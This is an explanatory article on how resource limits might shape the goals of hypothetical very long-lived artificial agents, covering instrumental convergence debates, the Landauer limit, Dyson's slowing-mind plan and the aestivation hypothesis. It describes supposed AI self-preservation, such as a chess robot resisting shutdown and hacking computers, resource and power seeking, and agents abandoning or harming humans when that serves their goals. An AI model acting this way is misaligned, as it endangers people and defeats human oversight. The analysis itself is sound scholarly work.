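# Long-run goals of very long-lived artificial agents under resource constraints

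## What limits a very long-lived agent, and how limits could affect its goals

A very long-lived artificial agent is a system that pursues goals and can keep itself, or faithful successors, running for thousands to trillions of years. Nobody has built one, but research on the idea goes back to the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1979 work on the far future of life and draws on cosmology, the physics of computation and the philosophy of action. Such an agent has no natural lifespan like an animal's, because machines can replace worn parts and software can move to new hardware. But it needs energy and matter to run, and the expansion of the universe puts all but a finite share of both beyond its reach. This raises the questions of how that limit would affect the agent's goals, and whether the agent would have its own reasons to keep humans alive, working, or able to decide anything.

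### Final goals and instrumental reasons

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves another goal. Someone who loves music and takes a job to pay for a piano has music as a final goal and an instrumental reason to work. The distinction matters because an outsider can sometimes predict an agent's instrumental reasons without knowing anything about its final goals.

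The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave this idea its modern form in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). He expected advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. His example in the transcript of a 2008 conference talk (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) is a robot that wants only to play chess. It will resist being switched off, because then it would play no more chess, and it will try to break into other people's computers so that it can play more. He argued that almost any goal gives an agent a use for "space, time, free energy and matter".

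The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones. These include self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology, and resources.

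Bostrom thinks an agent without rivals would have reason to keep gathering resources after it had enough hardware to run on. With mature technology, it could use spare matter and energy to think faster, run longer, make backups or build defences. Getting more resources would also take far less effort once the agent could build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself, because a single successful launch could start the settlement of a large part of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the resources of other stars to guard it. Bostrom also imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep spending resources on rechecking the count for as long as it has nothing better to do. He makes exceptions for agents that lack an easy way to expand, and for latecomers that find competitors already hold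 everything.

### Doubts about resource-seeking by default

Bostrom argues that because certain things would be useful to most agents, most agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Money would help him with many of his aims, he writes, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about fairness and about other people. An agent with several goals weighs them against each other. Even an agent that does pursue resources may stop well short of taking enough to ruin everyone else, and arguments for catastrophe require one that goes that far. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds a gap at an earlier step, because Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

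Attempts to close the gap with mathematics have had mixed success. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of shuffling rewards among the states of a simple world, the best policy steers towards states that leave more options open. Being switched off is a state with no exits, so under most shuffles the best policy avoids it. Thorstad responds with the example of Dreamland, a large network of harmless states (counting sheep, say) that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that under most shuffles the best policy is to go there and stay. Someone who replies that a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as much the same can no longer predict behaviour by counting options, and so also loses the argument that the agent would avoid being switched off.

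In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about the choices of a superintelligent agent, Sia, if her desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. If she has only two acts to choose from, we can't predict her choice, because she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, a slight pattern appears. Suppose one of them leads to a single outcome for certain and another gives four outcomes equal chances. The worth of the certain act to Sia is one random number, while the worth of the other act is an average of four, which tends to be closer to the middle. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best of the available acts, and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's formula, the spread of our guesses about an act's worth is proportional to √ΣP(W)², where P(W) is the probability that the act gives outcome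 W. This quantity is 1 for the certain act and ½ for the other.

Gallow finds that random desires give Sia a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that leave her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources as such. The bias towards keeping present desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. That would matter a good deal for a very long-lived agent, because value drift, the gradual and unintended change of an agent's final goals, has more time to build up.

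In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) sees more truth in the convergence thesis. He describes a situation by the gambles it makes available to an agent. If one situation offers every gamble that another offers and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the one with more gambles. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power roughly fit this description, though Tarsney concedes that this takes some idealising.

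Real choices are seldom that simple. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can either remove one and draw evenly from the rest, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that likes nine of the ten should remove the bad one, which guarantees a good result, while making a good outcome more likely would give only a 92% chance of a good result. An agent that likes just one of the ten should make that one more likely, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Predicting which option an agent will take therefore requires knowing something about its goals. For this reason, Tarsney expects the thesis to predict most about agents with a real chance of gaining near-absolute power, and fairly little about agents in a crowded world where seeking power is risky.

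Gallow and Tarsney both grant that the system has goals and acts on them, but the engineer Eric Drexler does not. *The Resource Frame* (Drexler 2026), a revised version of an essay he published in November 2025 as "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything", contrasts evolution, which selected whole organisms for staying alive, with machine learning, which selects parameters for doing well on tasks. The training objective does not include the system's own persistence. On his account, training by default produces a capability that responds when someone gives it a task or a role. Drexler accepts that the convergence argument holds for systems that do pursue final goals, and that people could build them. A long-lived agent is by definition such a system, so his argument bears on whether one will ever exist but hardly on how it would behave.

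### Entropy, free energy and the Landauer limit

Free energy, the part of a system's energy that can still do useful work, has the strongest case among the disputed resources for being useful whatever an agent's goal. It is also the only one that recycling cannot restore. An agent uses up free energy, although the total amount of energy stays the same. For example, a hot stone in a cold room can drive a small engine until the stone and the room reach the same temperature. All the energy is still there then, but no engine can run on it.

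Physicists track the loss with entropy, a measure of disorder that never falls in a closed system. Measured in bits, the entropy of a system that is equally likely to be in any of 2ᴺ arrangements is N. A system's negentropy is the difference between its maximum entropy and its current entropy, which is how much more disorder it can absorb.

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, tied these quantities to computing in 1961. To erase a bit is to set it to zero whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the memory loses one bit of entropy, which in physical units is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. The usual recipient is a heat bath, meaning surroundings so large that they absorb heat without warming. Heat Q raises the entropy of a bath at temperature T by Q/T. Setting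 Q/T at no less than k ln 2 gives the least energy that the computer must give off as heat for each bit it erases:

E = kT ln 2

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature, about 300 K, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) estimates that modern computers use about a billion times that much. At 3 K, close to the temperature of empty space today, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. One joule can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at room temperature and a hundred times as many at 3 K, which is why writers on the far future care so much about temperature. Space will keep cooling as it expands, but if the expansion keeps accelerating at a constant rate, the temperature will not fall below a minimum called the de Sitter temperature.

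Conversely, a memory full of zeros can be used to obtain work, as *Second Thoughts on the Second Law* (2018) points out. An engine can draw heat from its surroundings and turn it into as much as kTN ln 2 of work, so long as N blank bits fill up with random digits. The blank memory is a store of negentropy that its owner can use up, even though it holds no fuel in the ordinary sense.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, which a computer can in principle avoid. A program loses information whenever two different states lead to the same next state, because the earlier state can't then be recovered from the later one. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) says that a programmer can rewrite any deterministic computation so that each state has only one possible predecessor, provided the computer keeps a copy of its input. In principle,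 a computation rewritten this way has no minimum energy requirement.

A careful agent could cut its energy use enormously, but probably not to zero. Some of Bennett's model machines rely on random thermal motion to move from step to step, and their energy losses approach zero only as they run more and more slowly. Others run at full speed and lose nothing, but only if no outside noise ever reaches them. Bennett also notes that most discussions ignore hardware errors. A machine that lasts for a billion years will make errors, and correcting them requires erasing the record of what went wrong, which uses energy.

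### The cosmic timetable

Estimates of how long the supply of free energy will last come from astronomy. Ćirković's *Forecast for the Next Eon* describes the order of events in a universe whose expansion accelerates: galaxies drift out of contact with each other, stars stop forming, the remains of dead stars slowly decay, and black holes evaporate by giving off faint radiation. Astronomers' usual estimates of the dates are rough, and the later ones are accurate only to within a few powers of ten.

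| Event | Years from now |
|---|---|
| The Sun runs out of hydrogen in its core | about 5 × 10⁹ |
| Ordinary star formation ends and the last small stars burn out | about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| A black hole with the mass of the Sun evaporates | about 10⁶⁷ |
| The largest black holes evaporate | about 10¹⁰⁰ |

An agent that lasted a trillion (10¹²) years would exist for two hundred times the Sun's remaining lifetime, and could still get energy from burning stars. After 10¹⁴ years, it would have to rely on stored energy, the remains of stars, or black holes.

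### Discounting

Whether any of these dates matter to an agent depends on its discount rate, the rate at which it values later benefits less than earlier ones. At a yearly rate r, a benefit t years away is worth (1 − r)ᵗ times as much as the same benefit today. An agent may discount later benefits because it is impatient or because it might not survive to enjoy them.

An agent with a 1% risk of destruction each year has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of lasting 1,000 years, or about 4 in 100,000. Any plan that pays off after 1,000 years is therefore worth almost nothing to it. If it can cut the yearly risk to 1 in 100,000, its chance of lasting that long rises to 99%. An agent that had already dealt with most threats to itself might therefore discount future payoffs very little.

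A high discount rate discourages investments with slow returns, and Bostrom allows that it might keep an agent from developing some technologies. But it doesn't necessarily stop an agent from expanding. If the agent plans to launch a probe 100 million years from now, discounting reduces the present value of both what the probe will gather and the resources the launch will use by about the same factor, so the balance between them stays roughly the same.

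### Three ways scarcity can act on goals

Scarcity most obviously changes the means an agent picks. The agent saves, hoards, waits or trades to serve the same final goals. In one unusual case, scarcity can also affect the final goals themselves. Storing a detailed set of goals takes memory, and consulting it takes processing. If keeping part of the set uses more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth, the agent has an instrumental reason to delete it, as both Omohundro and Bostrom observe. Omohundro thought this would seldom happen, but it seems less unlikely for an agent with dwindling resources, some of whose goals concern creatures it has not encountered for a billion years.

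Scarcity can also determine which agents survive. If many agents with different goals compete for a fixed supply, the ones that gather and defend the most will tend to leave the most copies, even if no agent's goals ever change. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, examine a version of this argument by Dan Hendrycks, who expects natural selection to give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (Boudry 2026) restates their answer, which is that the evolution of AI today looks more like the breeding of domestic animals, because people choose which systems to copy and they choose friendly and obedient ones. Drexler makes the same comparison. It fairly describes the present market, but domestication needs a breeder, so the comparison leaves open what happens among agents that copy themselves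 after people have stopped choosing.

Whether resources are abundant or scarce in an agent's training environment can also affect what it pursues. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to harvest trees where they were abundant. It learned to chop as fast as it could, and when its developers moved it to a new environment, it cut down all the trees there. He doubts that such cases tell us much about advanced systems, because the agents in them are very simple and broad training leaves less room for this kind of mistake.

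*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that drives are useful enough for training to produce them even where they don't quite match the task. Evolution, for example, gave people a separate desire for hot meals, though in theory it could have given them only a desire for descendants and left them to work out the rest. Language models may pick up such drives more directly. As Drexler notes, their training text is full of people who value their own survival and pursue power and resources, and a model can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts it to. He thinks such habits are easier to change than an evolved animal's drives.

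### What "keeping humans" can mean

An agent might leave humans alive, use their labour or advice, or wait for their approval before taking some actions, and a reason for one of these is often not a reason for the others. On leaving humans alive, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare the agent to a nation-state, which can seek power without destroying its competitors because it may also care a little about the people who live in them. On using human advice, Bostrom remarks that an agent with access to reliable experts may need little knowledge of its own, and in some circumstances humans could be those experts.

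Humans are "in the loop" when their labour, judgement or approval remains part of how the agent acts. They could survive for a very long time without being in the loop, for example on a protected reserve. Being in the loop also doesn't guarantee them any influence over decisions, since conscripted technicians would play a large part in the agent's affairs but have no say in them.

An agent can leave humans a say without giving up any of its own power. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza together who all want the same toppings and would all defer if anyone asked for something else, so each of them has complete power over the order. Once people want different things and will not defer, an agent that seeks power for itself will to some extent seek to take it from others.

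All three arrangements last only as long as the reasons behind them, and an agent with trillions of years ahead of it will face many situations in which those reasons might no longer hold. An agent whose final goal is to calculate the digits of pi may treat humans well for as long as that yields more digits. Bostrom warns that if destroying them would ever yield more, the agent will change its conduct at once.

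## Dyson's plan for endless life on a finite store of energy

In 1978 Freeman Dyson gave lectures on whether intelligent life could last forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. In the published version, *Time Without End* (Dyson, 1979), he argued that it could, even on a finite store of energy, if it thought more and more slowly and slept for more and more of the time. His plan is an example of scarcity changing how an agent lives but not its final goal.

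Dyson assumed an open universe, which is infinite in space and expands forever. Astronomers did not yet know that the expansion is speeding up, and he expected gravity to keep slowing it. He also assumed that protons never decay, since otherwise all matter would eventually turn into radiation.

### A mind that slows down as it cools

The plan depends on whether consciousness needs a particular material or only a particular structure. If it needs flesh and blood, it needs warmth and liquid water, and it must end when its galaxy runs out of free energy. Dyson assumed, as a working hypothesis, that structure is enough. A mind could then live in a computer, or in something like the intelligent cloud of dust in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*.

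Dyson then assumed that if a living creature were copied exactly, but with every energy halved, and the copy were placed in surroundings at half the temperature, it would be alive and have the same experiences, but would do everything at half the speed. Quantum mechanics makes this scaling law plausible, because a system's energies determine how fast its state changes, but Dyson admitted that no experiment could test it. The law compares copies that are each built for their own temperature, so he warned that it does not describe a lizard on a cold morning, which slows down much more sharply.

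Dyson measured subjective time in "moments of consciousness", which last about a second for a human being at 300 K. A mind at temperature θ has fθ moments per second, where f is 1/300 per kelvin per second. Its subjective time u is the total over its life:

u = f ∫ θ dt

Each moment also produces a fixed amount of entropy, Q, which Dyson called the mind's complexity. A person gives off about 200 watts, which comes to roughly 10²³ bits per moment, and for the whole human species he put Q at 10³³ bits. Getting rid of that much entropy at temperature θ means giving off heat of about kQθ, by the same reasoning that leads to the Landauer limit. Multiplying by the number of moments per second gives the power the mind uses:

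m = kfQθ²

A mind at half the temperature therefore thinks at half the speed on a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy.

### Why waste heat forces hibernation

If cooling were the only requirement, a mind could cool forever, with its temperature falling in proportion to t^(−3/4), where t is time. Its subjective time would then grow without limit while its total energy use stayed finite.

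The difficulty is waste heat, which the mind has to radiate into space. Dyson showed that the most power an object can radiate at low temperatures is proportional to Nθ³, where N is the number of electrons in the radiator. The mind's heat production falls only as θ². As it cools, its ability to lose heat shrinks faster than the amount of heat it has to lose, and below a certain temperature it can't keep up:

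θ_min ≈ (Q/N) × 10⁻¹² K

For a society as complex as humanity, with as many electrons as the Earth's biosphere (about 10⁴²), this minimum temperature is 10⁻²¹ K. Even a minimum this low defeats the simple plan, because a society at a constant temperature uses power at a constant rate and will exhaust any finite store. A bigger radiator lowers the minimum, but a society with finite matter can't keep enlarging it.

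Dyson's solution was for the society to hibernate, staying awake for only a fraction g of the time. While it sleeps, it is so cold that its metabolism effectively stops, but its radiator stays at θ and keeps shedding the heat from the last period of activity. This multiplies the minimum temperature by g. If the society reduces g and θ in proportion, it can stay above the minimum forever.

### How the sums work out

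With hibernation, the total subjective time and total energy use are:

u = f ∫ gθ dt

E = kfQ ∫ gθ² dt

If the temperature and the waking fraction both fall as t⁻ᵃ from today, the first integral becomes a multiple of ∫ t⁻²ᵃ dt and the second a multiple of ∫ t⁻³ᵃ dt. The integral of t⁻ᵖ from now to infinity is finite only if p is more than 1. Subjective time is therefore infinite if a is at most 1/2, and energy use is finite if a is more than 1/3. Both conditions hold when 1/3 < a ≤ 1/2. In Dyson's universe the background radiation eventually cools as about 1/t, faster than the society does, so space stays cold enough to absorb the society's heat.

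Dyson chose a = 3/8 as an example. His formulas give the following schedule, using his round figure of 10¹⁰ years for the present age of the universe.

| Age of the universe (years) | Temperature | Time awake | Average time per moment | Moments since today | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 300 K | all | 1 second | 0 | 100% |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.3 K | 1 part in 1,000 | 12 days | 10²⁰ | 10% |
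| 10²⁶ | 0.0003 K | 1 part in 1 million | 30,000 years | 10²² | 1% |

Dyson estimated that a society like ours would need a store of 6 × 10³⁰ joules, which would never quite run out. A rough check gives a similar figure. Ten billion people at 200 watts each use 2 × 10¹² watts, and with a = 3/8 the total equals that power sustained for eight times the present age of the universe. Dyson compared this to the energy the Sun gives off in eight hours. At the Sun's actual output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, it is a little over four hours, but the error doesn't affect the argument. The estimate covers only the heat of human bodies and leaves out industry, repairs and defence. Dyson calculated that the energy of a galaxy could support a society 10²⁴ times as complex, so there is plenty of room for these other uses.

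He also wanted this society to remember its past. A digital memory made from a finite number of atoms has a finite capacity, and Dyson thought it "hardly worthwhile" to be immortal if one had to keep erasing old memories to make room for new ones. An analogue memory could grow, because a quantity such as the angle between two stars can store a number, and an observer can measure that angle to more digits as the universe expands. The capacity grows only as the logarithm of time, so each equal addition takes many times longer than the one before.

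Dyson also found that two societies in different galaxies could exchange an unlimited number of radio messages on a finite amount of energy. In his example, where the transmitter and receiver each have a kilogram of electrons, the total is about 10⁹ watt-years.

### The objections of Krauss and Starkman

Twenty years later, after astronomers had found that the universe's expansion is accelerating, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that no civilisation can sustain conscious life forever. The simplest explanation of the acceleration is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density never changes. It would create a horizon about 18 billion light years away, beyond which space carries things away too fast for any signal or probe to reach them. By their calculation, everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies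 will be undetectable even in principle in a little over two trillion years, which would end the communication between distant galaxies that Dyson envisioned.

The energy inside the horizon is finite. Krauss and Starkman argued that a civilisation could not collect an infinite amount even in a universe without a cosmological constant. A machine that gathers matter by gravity has a limited reach, because the expansion of the universe eventually overcomes gravity. A machine that gathers radiation can grow without limit only if it starts out about ten thousand times as massive as the visible universe.

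Dyson had assumed a finite store of energy from the start, so none of this directly undermines his plan. The limit on information is a more serious problem. Information thins out as space expands, just as matter does, so a civilisation can gather only a finite amount of it. With a finite memory, it can perform only a finite number of different computations, and after that it can only repeat itself.

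The de Sitter temperature is a more direct threat to Dyson's integrals. In a universe with a cosmological constant, the horizon fills space with faint thermal radiation at a temperature of

T = ħc / 2πkR

where R is the distance to the horizon, c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Krauss and Starkman's value for R gives about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A radiator can't cool below this, because it would absorb as much heat as it gave off. A refrigerator could make the mind colder, but running it would use more energy than the extra cold saved. Nor can anyone run an engine on the radiation itself.

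If θ can never fall below T, then gθ² is always at least T times gθ. It follows from Dyson's two formulas that E is at least kQTu, so the subjective time is at most

u = E / kQT

For Dyson's society and store of energy, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ moments. That is far more than all human experience so far, but it is finite, and no choice of a can raise it.

Krauss and Starkman also think hibernation would fail in any expanding universe, because something has to wake the hibernating civilisation. An alarm clock uses energy to keep time. If it obeys Dyson's scaling law, it has a minimum temperature of its own and can't hibernate, so it eventually uses up the stored energy. Clocks also break. A civilisation can build in spares, but with a finite number of particles it can't postpone the last failure forever, and nobody would then be awake to repair the clock.

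Cooling eventually becomes harder. Dyson's formula for radiated heat stops working once the wavelength of the radiation is much larger than the radiator. An object will also only ever encounter a finite number of background photons, so it eventually loses contact with the heat bath that slow, reversible computers rely on.

All these arguments concern endless life. Krauss and Starkman estimate that the available energy could support creatures with a metabolism like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years. An agent planning for the next trillion years could ignore most of their objections, but it would still have to decide how to use a finite store of energy.

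### Dyson's reply

Dyson and his critics argued by email for two years. In *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (Dyson, 2001), he concluded that both sides could be right, because they had made different assumptions about life. Digital life stores information in separate states, like the zeros and ones in a computer, while analogue life stores it in continuously varying quantities, like the groove of an LP record.

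Dyson was answering an argument about energy levels. A finite system of fixed size has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Once the temperature is far below that gap, the system can't reach any higher level. It can hold some information but can't process it, so by Dyson's definition it is dead. He accepted that this happens to digital life.

For analogue life, Dyson returned to Hoyle's cloud. Its dust grains attract and repel each other with forces whose energies shrink as the grains move apart, so the cloud expands as it cools. Its temperature falls as 1/L, where L is its width. The space available to each grain grows as L³, but the grain's range of speeds narrows, which reduces the number of states by a factor of L^(3/2). The number of states open to each grain therefore still grows as L^(3/2), and no fixed energy gap ever stops the cloud from functioning.

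This is a good answer to the argument from energy levels. Krauss and Starkman themselves remarked that a radiating system might avoid the problem by growing as the universe expands. But the reply doesn't address alarm clocks or the de Sitter temperature. In a universe with a cosmological constant, a cloud can't keep growing, because space would carry its outer parts beyond the horizon, and it can't keep cooling either. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), which cites a 2004 text by Dyson on this point, the plan does not work if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

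### What depends on dark energy

Dark energy is the name for whatever drives the acceleration, and a cosmological constant is only one possibility. The de Sitter temperature is proportional to the square root of the dark energy's density. If the density slowly fell towards zero, the temperature would fall too, roughly as 1/t if the density declined as a power of the universe's size. That is faster than Dyson's society cools, so the society could follow his schedule again, though the problems with alarm clocks and finite information would remain.

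If dark energy faded enough for gravity to take over, the universe could stop expanding and collapse in a Big Crunch. This would be much worse for Dyson's society. In 1979 he calculated that, in a collapsing universe, the rising temperature of space would force its inhabitants to use infinite energy for a finite amount of subjective time. He wondered, though, whether they could use the billions of years before the end to break the universe open. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) surveys the possible kinds of dark energy and finds that most of them would eventually end life.

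The main evidence that dark energy is changing comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey that uses a telescope in Arizona to map tens of millions of galaxies. In March 2025 its team presented an analysis of three years of data in which the acceleration of the universe's expansion appeared to be weakening. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, found cosmologists divided over the result. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, was "very convinced". George Efstathiou of Cambridge said the team put the odds of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but he was even more confident that their interpretation was wrong.

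The case has since become somewhat weaker. In August 2026 the DESI team added a more precise measurement of the early expansion, based on how hydrogen gas absorbs the light of distant quasars. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, compared a constant dark energy with one that changes over time:

| Data | Preference for changing dark energy | Rough odds of a fluke |
|---|---|---|
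| DESI alone | 1.9 sigma | 1 in 17 |
| DESI and the cosmic microwave background | 2.7 sigma | 1 in 140 |
| Both, plus supernovae | 3.2 sigma | 1 in 700 |

Physicists usually want five sigma, or odds of less than 1 in a million, before claiming a discovery. With other collections of supernovae, Adame and colleagues got 3.0 and 3.5 sigma. The new quasar measurement agreed well with a constant, and adding it lowered the figure for DESI and the microwave background by about 0.3 sigma. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026), which analyzes galaxy clustering differently, likewise finds no significant sign of change in DESI's data alone, and 2.8 sigma with the microwave background. In *SPT-3G D1* (2026), two of three supernova collections now give less than 3 sigma when combined with DESI and the microwave background.

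A new catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae also suggests that dark energy may be changing (Lea 2026, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*). The final results of the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project in Chile, don't quite fit the standard theory either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). DESI has now completed its map of nearly 47 million galaxies and quasars, and according to *An Interplay Between Fractional Calculus and Holographic Dark Energy* (2026), it should allow a more precise test.

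Even with a firm detection, we would know little about the distant future. Adame and colleagues fitted a formula in which w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, changes linearly with the size of the universe. A cosmological constant has w = −1 at all times. Their best fit with all three kinds of data has w at about −0.82 today and rising. If that trend continued, w would grow without limit as the universe expanded, so the formula summarizes the past but is a poor forecast for the next trillion years. A long-lived agent could wait for better data, but not too long, because if dark energy is constant, the galaxies it needs to observe will disappear from view within about two trillion years.

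### What the plan assumes about goals

Dyson wrote that he was "mixing knowledge with values", and his plan makes sense only for an agent that values more subjective time and doesn't care how slowly that time passes. By the year 10²⁶, an agent on his schedule has one moment of experience every 30,000 years on average. This is no loss to an agent that only wants more experiences, but one that wants to guard a planet, or to finish a job before a rival does, can't be asleep for all but a millionth of the time.

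An agent that discounts by calendar time would see almost no value in the later part of the schedule. If it discounts by subjective time instead, thinking more slowly does not reduce the value of its future, but an infinite number of moments is still worth only a finite amount. A long finite life would then be almost as good as an endless one, and the agent would have little reason to take risks to live forever.

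Under the plan, repeated experience also counts as worth having, at least if memory is finite. Krauss and Starkman accept that a mind might shuffle the same data forever, perhaps in a kind of nirvana, but they do not think this should count as life. Dyson might have agreed, given how much he wanted a memory that could grow.

Dyson also kept the society's complexity, Q, fixed. This hardly mattered in his open universe, because a finite store of energy could support a society of any fixed size forever. With a cosmological constant, an agent has to choose between more minds and longer lives. The limit on subjective time, E / kQT, halves when Q doubles, so a society with twice as many minds gets half as much subjective time for each of them.

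People with ordinary bodies need to stay near 300 K, so ten billion of them would use up Dyson's entire store in about 100 billion years. Each moment of their lives would take about 10³² times as much energy as the same moment in a mind at the de Sitter temperature. An agent that cared only about total subjective time, and counted a machine copy's time as equal to a person's, would have a strong reason to move people out of their bodies or stop supporting them. An agent that valued human beings as they are now would have to accept far less subjective time in total.

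## The proposal to wait for a colder universe before computing

Dyson's society starts thinking at once and slows down as the universe cools. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, proposed that an agent should instead gather as much energy and matter as it can, then leave them almost unused for about a trillion years. They called this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot season. They calculated that waiting could multiply the computing an agent gets from its resources by up to 10³⁰.

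The three researchers wanted to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large and old universe. Perhaps old civilisations exist but are asleep. Sandberg thinks it likelier that aliens don't exist or are very far away, as he says in a 2017 FAQ with Ćirković (on the same web page as his 2019 essay *A small step for machinekind?*). But the physics would apply to any agent that wanted as much computation as possible.

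### Why energy goes further in the cold

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a joule erases more bits in colder surroundings. In the long run, the coldest large heat bath will be the background radiation of space, now at about 3 K. Very large black holes are colder at present, but in about 520 billion years the radiation will be colder than a black hole of a billion solar masses. Once the universe expands at a constant exponential rate H, the temperature of this radiation follows

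T(t) = T₀ e^(−Ht)

At the expansion rate Sandberg and colleagues use, the temperature of the universe falls tenfold about every 32 billion years until it reaches the de Sitter temperature, which they put at 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Their factor of 10³⁰ comes from the ratio of 3 K to this minimum. An agent that turned the mass of the Earth into energy and used it in the coldest era could do more computing than one that used up the whole observable universe today.

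Waiting can be worth more than expanding. By the proposal's estimates, an agent expanding at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 70,000 times the mass of one supercluster of galaxies. An agent that stayed in its own supercluster could make up the difference in computation by waiting about 155 billion years.

### The six assumptions

As an explanation of why we see no aliens, the hypothesis needs six things to be true:

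1. Some civilisations matured much earlier than ours.
2. They can spread over large volumes of space and control what is there.
3. They have solved their coordination problems.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilisations.
5. At least some of them aestivate.
6. Aestivation is largely invisible.

Sandberg and colleagues think the first two are likely. Many planets are older than the Earth, and a billion-year head start would be plenty of time to settle the local supercluster with self-copying machines.

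They find coordination and defence harder to judge. One impatient faction could use up the stored resources while everyone else slept, so they picture a civilisation that can settle its internal disputes and act almost as a single agent. It would leave machines on guard to stop invaders, its own members who woke early, and any young civilisation that tried to launch self-copying probes. In the FAQ, Sandberg and Ćirković say humanity could test the hypothesis by building such probes, but the test might be dangerous.

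The sixth assumption has observable consequences. A sleeping owner would want to stop processes that lose useful matter, such as collisions that fling gas and stars out of galaxies, or the cosmic expansion that carries clusters apart. Any effort to move galaxies would be very visible, and astronomers have seen no sign of one. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any sleepers nearby either have modest hoards or don't mind if their territories lose contact with each other. Ordinary starlight does not rule out sleepers, because a star like the Sun radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime, and an agent able to turn mass into energy would lose little by letting it burn.

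An agent planning its own future can ignore the first and last assumptions. It still needs to be able to reach and collect resources, to stay unified and secure enough to keep them, and to have a reason to want so much computation.

### Do nearly all goals benefit from more computation?

Sandberg and colleagues argue that pursuing a goal requires resources or changes information. Some agents value states of the world, such as happy minds or knowledge, and producing more of these takes more resources. Others value actions, but any action with a discernible effect moves the world from one distinguishable state to another, which is a change of information. In their FAQ, Sandberg and Ćirković apply this even to falling in love, which changes a mind's state.

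This shows that pursuing almost any goal involves some computation, but not that more computation is always better. The FAQ gives exceptions, such as a civilisation that wants to complete a perfect artwork and needs only enough resources to finish it, or one that wants a pleasant life on its own planet and has little use for a supercluster. Gallow's and Tarsney's doubts about resource-seeking in general also apply here. Sandberg and colleagues also allow that some kinds of value might come directly from energy without computation, in which case waiting for a colder universe would not help.

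What an agent values also affects how far it should expand before it sleeps. If it wants as many happy minds as possible, the minds don't need to talk to each other, so it should spread as far as it can. If it wants to develop the deepest possible philosophy, all its parts need to stay in contact, and it gains nothing by settling beyond the galaxies that gravity will hold together.

### Why a mature agent might discount little

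A trillion-year wait makes sense only for an extremely patient agent. Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons to expect such patience. A mature civilisation has probably removed most threats to itself, so it has little reason to discount the future for the risk of destruction. Civilisations that act on the largest scales may also tend to be patient because of a selection effect, since impatient ones never begin projects that take millions of years. And a civilisation that has already seen most of what the present universe offers would miss little by waiting.

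An agent made of software could also pause itself. If it discounts future rewards by the time it experiences, a trillion-year pause doesn't reduce the value it places on a reward, which seems to arrive at once. The paper also cites the philosopher John Broome for the view that it makes sense to discount commodities, but perhaps not well-being.

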